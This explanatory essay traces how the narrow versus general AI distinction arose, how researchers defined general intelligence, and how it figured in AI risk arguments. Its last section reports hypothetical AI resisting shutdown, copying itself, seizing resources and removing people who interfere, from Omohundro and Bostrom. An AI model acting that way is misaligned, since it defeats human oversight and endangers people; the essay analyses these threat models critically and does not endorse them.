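# Narrow AI and general AI: how the distinction shaped arguments about risk and why it weakened

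## Where the terms "narrow" and "general" came from

Researchers have long sorted artificial intelligence (AI) systems into two kinds. Narrow AI can do only one task or one family of tasks, such as playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, though definitions differ in how much they require. The distinction became important in the debate about AI risk because many people who warned of danger expected it to arrive with AGI, so they wanted to know when someone would build AGI.

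The founders of AI in the 1950s had no name for narrow AI, because they were aiming at general intelligence and expected their early programs to lead to it. The terms "narrow" and "general" became standard only in the 2000s, after decades in which programs had become very good at single tasks but still could not do anything else.

### The founders' aim

In the summer of 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to bring ten people together at Dartmouth College for two months. They were John McCarthy of Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Their application is the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest citation for the phrase "artificial intelligence", according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*.

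*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) set out a general ambition in its first paragraph. It started from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a summer's work might bring a significant advance on at least one of these. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but they thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs.

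The application's aim was general, but the individual research plans at the back began with small problems. Rochester hoped to write a program for "some limited class of problems" that call for originality. Shannon remarked that any machine or animal can cope with only a limited class of environments, and proposed to start with very simple ones and work upwards, instead of starting with chess or theorem-proving.

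Most of the field worked that way for the next decade, usually on the showier tasks that Shannon had wanted to postpone. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Allen Newell (1983) found that each of the major early programs demonstrated that a machine could perform a single difficult, well-defined task, such as playing checkers, doing symbolic integration or balancing assembly lines.

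### The General Problem Solver

Newell himself had worked on a major exception, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which he built with Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw and which first ran in 1957. It grew out of their earlier program for proving theorems in logic. Newell (1963) explained in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* that the name expressed both "an aspiration" that the program should handle a wide range of tasks and the fact that much of its organisation did not depend on the task.

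GPS worked by means-ends analysis. The program compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference between them, and tried an action that tended to reduce that kind of difference. If the action could not be applied yet, the program set a new goal of making it applicable and repeated the process for that goal. It looked up actions in what UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes as a table of connections, which paired each kind of difference with the actions that may help.

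A sample problem from the 1963 guide shows the idea. P, Q and R stand for any statements, and the task is to turn

R and (if not-P then Q)

into

(Q or P) and R

using only accepted rules of logic. Comparing the two lines turns up a difference in order: R comes first in one and last in the other. The table connects differences of order with the rule that lets the two sides of an "and" change places, and applying it gives "(if not-P then Q) and R". Now R is where it should be, but the part in brackets contains an "if" where the target has an "or". A second rule replaces "if not-P then Q" with "P or Q", which means the same. That leaves "(P or Q) and R", with P and Q the wrong way round, and one more swap finishes the job.

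Because nothing in this loop is specific to logic, the same program could also work on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a party must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. The program needed a different set of objects, differences and moves for this puzzle.

Before GPS could work in a new domain, a programmer had to work out what counted as a difference and what reduced it, which is often the hard part of understanding a problem. This limited the program's generality. In the version that Newell documented, the core of GPS took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the material for logic another 2,100, and the material for the river puzzle 900. Those were the only two domains that anyone had completed for it. The river puzzle even needed a special routine for its moves, since they did not fit easily into the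 form that Newell and his colleagues had used for logic.

McCarthy (1986) argued in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that GPS failed as a general problem solver because problems do not in general take the form of turning one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge people use to reach their goals does not fit into rules of that type. He credited GPS with being the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the particular subject. He added that if it had turned out to be really general, Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success for AI might have come true.

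Newell kept pursuing this aim. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how he focused more and more on the limitations and inflexibility of those first programs, and ended his career working on Soar, a system he and his colleagues meant as a step towards a single theory of the whole mind.

### Expert systems and the edge of the domain

By the mid-1960s, a common complaint about AI was that programs could do tasks people find hard but not the trivial ones called common sense. Newell, who warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, calls this the issue of power versus generality and dates it very roughly to 1965–1975. During those years, many researchers worked on tiny made-up puzzles, such as how a monkey might get bananas that were out of reach, to find out how everyday reasoning could happen at all. Expert systems then brought interest back to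 real problems.

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules. A programmer interviews the specialist and writes the rules, and a fairly simple program chains them together. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s, used symptoms and laboratory results to identify the bacterium that was probably making a patient ill.

Companies bought such systems in the 1980s to put an employee's knowledge of a specific job into a machine, and generality had little to do with the decision. McCarthy notes that a programmer who accepts tight limits on what the rules can express gets a relatively fast program in return. Vendors could also sell the engine without any rules, as a "shell", for customers to fill with their own. Like GPS, a shell was meant to be one engine for many domains, but its performance depended mostly on the domain knowledge added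 to it.

MYCIN ran into trouble with problems just outside its rules. It had many rules about bacteria, but, as McCarthy points out, its notation could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, or represent any other process that unfolds in time. His other example is canning, where a container counts as sterile if it is sealed and holds no living bacteria. A person sees that heating a sealed can will sterilise it. A program of MYCIN's type can use the definition only by filling in particular bacteria, so it would need a list of every bacterium in the can and would have to deal with each individually.

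McCarthy had worked on this problem for almost thirty years and saw little promise in just adding more rules. The rule that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds whose feet are set in concrete, and a determined critic can always think of another. In the late 1970s logicians found a way for a program to assume that a bird can fly unless the known facts imply something abnormal about it. This helped a good deal, but it did not produce what McCarthy considered the key to the problem, a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could consult for any purpose. In 1986 he judged generality "almost as unsolved as ever".

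McCarthy was the leading advocate of building AI on formal logic, so his proposed solution is more open to dispute than the problems he described. One of those problems was that even a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with how it stored its data.

### Chess as a false signpost

While expert systems were showing how little a program could know outside its field, many people still thought chess would be different. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In a 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", a line quoted in *What is AGI?*, an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group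 concerned with the risks of advanced AI. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of machine ultra-intelligence, his term for a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity.

The idea is appealing because a person who plays chess at that level has to plan, judge and learn from defeat, and can use those abilities elsewhere. If a machine needed the same abilities to play as well, it could use them for other purposes too.

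Newell and his colleagues saw the weak point. As MIRI also records, they allowed that there might be a trick to chess, some device that was to human thought "as the wheel to the human leg". Such a device would be very effective, but it would work quite differently from human thought and wouldn't help anyone understand it. They thought no such device was in sight.

Chess programs came to succeed mainly through fast search. By 1975, Newell reports, successful programs were examining a million positions for each move in tournament play. McCarthy, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, later explained that such programs capture some of what human players do but rely on the limited effective branching of the tree of possible moves, which lets a fast machine search deep into it. IBM's Deep Blue took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2. It won the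 rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997, searching about 200 million positions a second, but it could not play checkers.

Ben Goertzel (2007), an AI researcher who had spent years trying to build general systems, concluded that progress on narrow programs like these had contributed surprisingly little to general AI. He had an interest in saying so, since he was arguing for a separate line of research. But chess does support the narrower point that success at one task, even one that people find hard, is weak evidence of ability at others.

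It was fair to downgrade Deep Blue's achievement. People who had treated chess as a sign of broader progress expected the winning machine to have abilities that would carry over to other work, and it had none. A sceptic might still object that people always raise the standard once machines meet it, and there is some truth in this. Newell noted that critics denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s, and that in the 1960s one occasionally heard that machines might solve problems but could never really learn.

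### Strong and weak AI, a different question

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished strong AI from weak AI in "Minds, Brains, and Programs", and people have confused these terms with narrow and general AI ever since. Weak AI is the view that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind and that a program can simulate thinking. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things.

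Searle attacked the strong claim with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person receives questions in Chinese and, by following the rules, produces answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position because it only manipulates symbols by rule. Many philosophers and AI researchers disagree, often arguing that the understanding belongs to the whole system rather than to the person inside it.

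Searle's argument does not depend on how many tasks a machine can do. He could grant that a machine can do every job a person can and still deny that it has a mind. A machine could also have a mind and be able to do very little. McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, a remark that Searle quoted with some scorn, and a thermostat with beliefs would be such a machine. Someone worried about what AI systems might do in the world therefore needs to ask about their abilities, and can leave open whether they have minds.

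### How the words settled

McCarthy came close to the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in August 1971, while drafting his Turing Award lecture. His notes, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), contrast programs for "particular intellectual activities" with "a general artificial intelligence" able to tackle any problem that a human can. He never published the lecture, and the expression did not catch on.

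The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain and could replace human intelligence in industry and war. The term was therefore part of a discussion of danger from the start, though hardly anyone noticed at the time.

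The term "AGI" came into wide use by another route. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 about approaches to powerful AI with broad abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

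Goertzel dates the book to 2005. The volume itself carries a 2007 copyright, and 2007 is the date that other writers generally give.

The origin of "narrow AI" is less clear. Goertzel believed he had picked it up from a book by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. Kurzweil's best-known book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses the term for systems that perform a specific function that once required human intelligence. But in Goertzel's account of the search for a title, Kurzweil was already contrasting "narrow AI" with "strong AI" by about 2002, so the 2005 book may have spread the term without being its source.

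Kurzweil's pairing also helps explain the confusion with Searle, because Kurzweil used "strong AI" to mean roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel objected that the phrase already had a meaning in philosophy. He also thought its natural opposite, "weak AI", was needlessly rude to the people who built systems like Deep Blue, which played chess well.

He had doubts about his own term too. He conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Some systems can still be more general than others, so generality is a matter of degree. But the labels "narrow" and "general" tend to suggest two separate categories, with every system in one or the other.

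### Four properties under two labels

The term "general" also combined at least four requirements. In 2007, Goertzel described an intelligence that could solve more than one problem, and could enter an unfamiliar situation and work out "autonomously and proactively" how to achieve its goals there. It should learn a game from examples instead of having the rules built in, and pick up the language and customs of a new country as a person does. The book he was editing was about abilities at the human level and beyond. In people these abilities tend to occur together, which may be why hardly anyone separated them, but the machines in this history had them in many different combinations.

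Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. GPS was an attempt at breadth, and by 1963 it could do two kinds of task. Depth is how well a system does its tasks, usually compared with people. Deep Blue had great depth but little breadth, since it played chess at world-champion level and did nothing else.

Autonomy is how far a system pursues a goal without human direction. It does not follow from either of the others. MYCIN contained a great deal of knowledge about infections, but it offered its conclusions to a physician, who decided what to do. The Stanford car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, completed the whole course with nobody at the wheel. Goertzel still lists it as narrow AI, correctly, because all it did was drive.

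Transfer means using what was learned in one domain to do better in another, and it is the easiest of the four to mistake for breadth. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI" that a team makes by combining many of the best narrow programs. It could perform many tasks, a few of them at a superhuman level. Yet a lesson learned in one part need not improve any other part, and the whole system might fail at a problem that none of its parts had been built for. An observer could not distinguish such a machine from one that transfers its learning by looking only at the tasks each can do, and would have to test both on something new.

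## What makes an intelligence general

Whether a machine like the Kludge AI counts as general depends on how one defines and measures generality. Since 2007 researchers have proposed several exact or nearly exact definitions of intelligence that include breadth or learning, as well as practical tests that a machine either passes or fails. The definitions place systems on a scale with no point where narrow AI stops and general AI starts.

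### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They surveyed about 70 existing definitions and condensed them into one: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) expresses this definition as a formula.

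They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The environment might be a game of chess that pays a reward for winning, or a game of guessing how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean the following:

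- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses actions.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
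- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ is the resulting score.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, so the environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they see a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, even though a polynomial that continues with 58 also fits those four numbers.

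Suppose a specialist collects the full reward of 1 in one environment of complexity 3, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 2^(−3), or 0.125. A second system collects the full reward in fifty environments of complexity 10, and nothing elsewhere. Each environment adds 1/1024, so its score is 50/1024, or about 0.049. The specialist scores about two and a half times as much, although the second system succeeds in fifty times as many environments. The second system would need 128 such environments to match the specialist's score.

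So a high score does not simply mean that an agent does well at many tasks. In practice this matters less than the example suggests, because most specialists work in environments that take many bits to describe. Chess is one of them, so its weight is tiny. Deep Blue gets little reward in any other environment, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) still criticizes the weighting, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

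The choice of reference machine causes a more serious problem. If describing the specialist's environment took two more bits on a different machine, while the descriptions of the other fifty stayed the same length, the specialist's score would fall to 2^(−5), about 0.031, and the ranking would reverse. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple.

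Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this effect has no limit. For any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. The agent that does nothing scores well if nearly all the weight goes to an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. A reference machine can assign that weight by giving the environment a short enough description. Every other environment keeps a little weight, as the formula requires, but doing nothing is now close to the best possible policy. A similar construction gives a score near zero to AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its own reference machine.

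Nobody would choose such a machine in practice, and Leike and Hutter call the ones in their proofs unnatural. But ruling them out requires a criterion for what makes a machine natural, and they report that the best-known attempt to find one failed. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still describes the choice of machine as "highly nontrivial". A score therefore depends on a prior decision about which environments count as simple. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the original measure is only a theoretical definition and unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

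Whichever machine one picks, an agent's score falls strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does and others never give any. Legg and Hutter ranked a series of agents on this scale, from one that acts at random, through learners that remember more or plan further ahead, up to AIXI. They were unsure where humans would rank. Much of the human brain deals with information from the senses, which makes it "quite specialised", and they thought some machine learning algorithms might compare well with it.

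### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

In a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defined intelligence less formally as efficient cross-domain optimisation. Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger.

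The word "efficient" is there because of cases like evolution. Natural selection works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it needs millions of real trials. Yudkowsky considers it extremely stupid by human standards. He suggested measuring how well a system achieves its goals and dividing by the resources it uses. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser adopted this as a working definition but admitted it was still vague. He thought one could make it more precise by fixing a standard set of goals and environments, with more weight on the ones people care about. Skill at science, for example, would count for more than skill at abstract painting. The result would closely resemble Legg and Hutter's formula with a penalty for resource use, except that the weights would depend on human interests.

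The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, because a system's output depends on many inputs and each affects it differently. He thought the hard part was deciding how to group tasks and inputs, and which inputs to call intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's alternative, a function relating inputs to outputs like those economists use for production, also has trouble, because a hypothesis or a new drug design has no obvious unit of output.

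Another commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks at the level of a nine-year-old and a phone that uses a thousandth of the resources to think at the level of an eight-year-old. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but dividing performance by resources would put the phone far ahead. This matters for AI risk because an inefficient system can still be powerful. Yudkowsky allows for this in his post by suggesting that people who want to discuss raw impact should talk about optimisation power directly.

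His definition also treats generality as a matter of degree. He writes that humans are "much more cross-domain" than bees, beavers or Deep Blue, but accepts that no mind could do well in every possible universe. He notes that even in this one, people are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs.

### Efficiency at learning new skills

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that judging intelligence by what a system can do is a mistake, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. The program OpenAI Five, for example, beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of practice. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted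 version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Written out, the intelligence of a system over some range of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value that the person doing the measuring places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the system up to that level, Pr(C) is the probability that the system's training takes that course, and the sum runs over all such courses. The remaining three terms concern information:

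- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the amount of relevant new information it receives during training, in the same units.
- GD, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

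Suppose two systems face a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and each starts with a tenth of the solution (P = 0.1). If the first needs experience of 0.3 to solve the task and the second needs 0.7, their ratios are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. They end up equally skilled, but the first is twice as intelligent on this task. Chollet measures these quantities using the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did, so his formula also needs a reference machine and nobody can compute it exactly.

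He states that general intelligence is "not a binary property" and prefers to speak of degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every position does not generalise at all, because nothing in the game can be new to it. A program that can tell cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen before generalises locally. A car that could drive itself anywhere would generalise broadly, though within one kind of activity. Humans generalise "extremely", since they can learn tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have met before.

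Humans, too, are good at only a limited range of tasks. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet compares general intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at many sports, but no human body can survive unaided on Venus. He therefore calls it conceptually unsound to aim for AGI in an absolute sense. He argues that researchers should choose a range of tasks and a level to reach within it, and he recommends the range of human tasks.

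To make the idea testable, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that later became an important test for language models. A typical puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can solve most of the puzzles without practice. Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

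*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a test like ARC may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle, while definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass easily. Chollet's approach also has a practical limit, because a system that had learned very inefficiently, from an enormous amount of data, would score low on intelligence but might still be able to do a great deal of harm or good.

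### Tests with a pass mark

Other researchers suggested practical tests, and Muehlhauser listed several in MIRI's August 2013 explainer, in what seemed to him increasing order of difficulty. In the coffee test, which Goertzel and colleagues proposed in 2012, a robot has to go into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee, which includes finding the machine and the coffee and discovering what the buttons do. The idea came from Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, who had predicted that nobody would ever build such a robot. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a machine has to enrol at a university, take classes as humans do and get its degree.

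Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early researchers, proposed the employment test. To pass it, AI programs must at least have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. Muehlhauser leaned towards this test and imagined an official list of jobs, each with an exam, such as the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence in the United States.

Somebody has to decide where to put the pass mark, so a pass-or-fail test doesn't supply the sharp line that the other definitions lack. Chollet, for instance, classes the coffee test as broad generalisation, one step below generality, because a robot could pass it with abilities useful only for housework. The natural result of the employment test is the percentage of jobs a system can do, and Nilsson's proposal gives no reason to treat a system that can do 90% of them as different in kind from one that can do 80%.

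Developers may also pass a test in a way its designers did not expect, as happened with chess. Muehlhauser admitted that if he had been a researcher in the 1960s, he might well have seen a car like Google's driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived. Google built it using what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in great detail beforehand.

### Four hard cases

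A pocket calculator does not count as generally intelligent under any of the definitions, but they differ in how they treat the least general systems. Legg and Hutter would give it a very low score, though not zero. In Chollet's terms it does not generalise at all, because its designers built in everything it needs for arithmetic. This distinction separates systems that can deal with something new from those that can't, but it does not separate narrow systems from general ones, since a program that recognises cats falls on the same side as a human. The calculator also multiplies ten-digit numbers, which Chollet lists among the tasks that human minds are badly suited to, so even a clearly general intelligence can lack abilities that a narrow system has.

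Human specialists are harder to classify. A chess grandmaster may be mediocre or worse at most other jobs, so a list of current skills would make the grandmaster look rather narrow. Muehlhauser conceded that probably no single human could pass his exams for a long list of jobs, though he thought many unusually able people could if they had a lifetime to train for each. People call the grandmaster general because of what he or she could learn. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it.

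A weak system might attempt any task but do almost all of them badly. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner is one such system, and they consider it more intelligent than Deep Blue, though it would fail the employment test at every job. For Chollet, the result depends on whether the system improves with practice, because a task it never learns to do well enough is outside its range. These judgments differ because "general" can mean breadth alone or breadth with some minimum competence, and most definitions of AGI require both breadth and competence.

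The Kludge AI has the depth that this weak system lacks, at least in places. Muehlhauser had in mind what Google seemed to be attempting. Its head of research, Alfred Spector, had suggested that systems would become intelligent if the company combined its database of facts, its language software and its neural networks with feedback from users. Muehlhauser expected the Kludge AI's abilities to be very uneven, but he noted that an individual human's abilities are too. He also expected its abilities to rise together if its owners gave it more hardware, much as a person who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. So neither uneven skills nor a correlation between them would show that it was narrow.

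He denied that a Kludge AI was general because it would not "necessarily" cope with arbitrary problems or transfer what it had learned. With the word "necessarily", this is a claim about what to expect from joining programs together, so a particular Kludge AI could still turn out to be general.

The formal definitions differ on how intelligent a kludge can be. Leike and Hutter prove that an agent could come as close as one likes to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a long enough table. No one could build this table in practice, but this extreme kludge would score very high on Legg and Hutter's formula. Under Yudkowsky's definition, its enormous size would count against it. Chollet would give it almost no credit, because its makers would have supplied the answers in advance.

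A task can distinguish a Kludge AI from a more general system only if it is new to the developers as well as to the system, because developers who know a puzzle can solve it themselves and write the solution into the program. Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies from IQ tests in this way. A tester could also change the rules of a familiar task. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers reworked it.

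Testing for transfer requires a separate experiment. A tester could take two identical copies of the system, train one in some domain, and see how quickly each learns a second domain. If the trained copy learns faster, it has applied something it learned in the first domain. Two copies of a pure kludge should learn at the same rate, if they learn at all.

Neither kind of experiment is likely to produce a clear-cut result. Tasks can be more or less new, and one copy may learn the second domain 5% faster or five times faster. The builders might also include a part that learns, which would make the machine somewhat better at everything unfamiliar. Each such improvement would make it a little more general.

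### A line added to a scale

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) uses Chollet's definition and concludes that "general intelligence" describes a scale of generality. Universal intelligence and efficient cross-domain optimisation also come in degrees. To divide AI into two kinds under any of these definitions, someone has to choose a point on the scale, and people usually choose the human level. That choice is reasonable for many purposes, such as predicting effects on jobs, but it is an imprecise convention because humans differ from each other and each is good at different things.

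The convention caused little trouble at first because few systems fell in the middle of the scale. When Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007, the obvious examples were programs like Deep Blue at one end and people at the other, so moving the line between them did not reclassify any familiar system. New systems can fill that gap gradually, although its emptiness made it easy to treat as a natural boundary. Anyone who argues that danger begins at the line therefore needs a further reason to think that something changes abruptly there.

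## The argument that danger begins with general intelligence

The best-known reason for expecting an abrupt change when AI becomes general is an argument with five steps:

1. People dominate other species because they have general intelligence.
2. A narrow system cannot plan outside its domain, so when it fails, the damage stays local.
3. A general system could understand and manipulate people, acquire money and computers, and improve AI itself.
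4. Its goals might not be the ones its builders intended.
5. So the risk of catastrophe begins when someone builds a general system.

Catastrophe here means human extinction, or some other loss from which humanity could never recover.

Nobody wrote the argument down in quite this form. It combines and simplifies the work of four authors, published between 1965 and 2014. None of them said that danger begins with a machine that can merely do what people can do, and one thought that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous.

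### What the four authors claimed

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than people at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

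I. J. Good was mostly hopeful about the ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that humanity's survival depended on building it early. His warning takes up half a sentence, where he says the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and remarked that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

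Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, but the intelligence explosion he described requires only skill at designing AI. A machine that was better than any engineer at designing AI, and useless at everything else, could still design its successor. Designing a successor would require a general machine only if being that good at AI design required being good at most other things too.

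The comparison with other species owes much to *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky used "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to handle a wide range of tasks that other species cannot even comprehend. He thought people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein rather than of humans compared with mice. A chief executive may have a lower IQ than a starving professor, but the difference between them is small compared with the difference between either and a chimpanzee. Humans lacked impressive claws, teeth or armour, but beat the animals that had them by inventing weapons. Yudkowsky therefore expected a very intelligent machine to be good at persuasion and long-term strategy as well as mathematics.

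Yudkowsky warned against concluding that AI would wipe out humanity just because it could. He called this mistake the fallacy of the giant cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. Both arguments lack a reason why the machine would want to do these things. He argued instead that possible minds differ enormously, so builders who simply assume that their machine will be friendly could be disastrously wrong.

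Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on AGI, gave a reason why machines with very different goals might all behave badly. Whatever a system's goal is, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, improves its own software and acquires more resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and argued that they would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" unless the designers counteracted them.

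In a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist attempts to unplug it, because it couldn't play chess while switched off. It would also break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources. He said he did not care what the system's goal was or whether it used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

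The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He first observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, then defended two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine's only goal might be to calculate digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis develops Omohundro's point that certain intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal.

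Bostrom then added that the first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it. Whether it did would depend partly on how fast AI improves once it nears the human level. A machine in that position would have reason to remove people who might interfere, and to use the materials and energy they need to live. He therefore considered extinction a plausible default outcome.

In his view, this danger arises with superintelligence, which he defined as intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. He wrote that the goals and drives of weak agents "do not matter much" because such agents are easy to control and can do little damage. None of the four came closer to saying that narrow systems fail only locally. But a narrow system can be strong within its domain, as Deep Blue was at chess.

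### Dominance over other species

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) called the comparison between humans and other species suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on them. A single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes from large groups that build on the tools and knowledge of earlier generations, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for all of it.

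A defender of a sharp line between narrow and general intelligence could argue that if being cleverer than mice gave chimpanzees no power over them, perhaps intelligence gives power only above some critical level, which humans reached and chimpanzees did not. Bostrom describes human evolution in roughly this way. He says that fairly minor changes in the brain led to a great leap in ability because people could now think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate culture.

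Human evolution shows that a small change can have very large effects, but it doesn't show where the corresponding change would happen in AI. Machines do not have to develop abilities in the order that primates did. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't do anything a chimpanzee does. The level of intelligence at which human culture began to grow may also differ from the level at which a single machine becomes dangerous in a world where that culture already exists.

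The comparison has another weakness, which Carlsmith considers more important. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of the process that produces AI, though that control may not be enough. He still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire", because intelligent agents have already changed the Earth so much. That modest conclusion is reasonable and does not require a sharp line between narrow and general AI.

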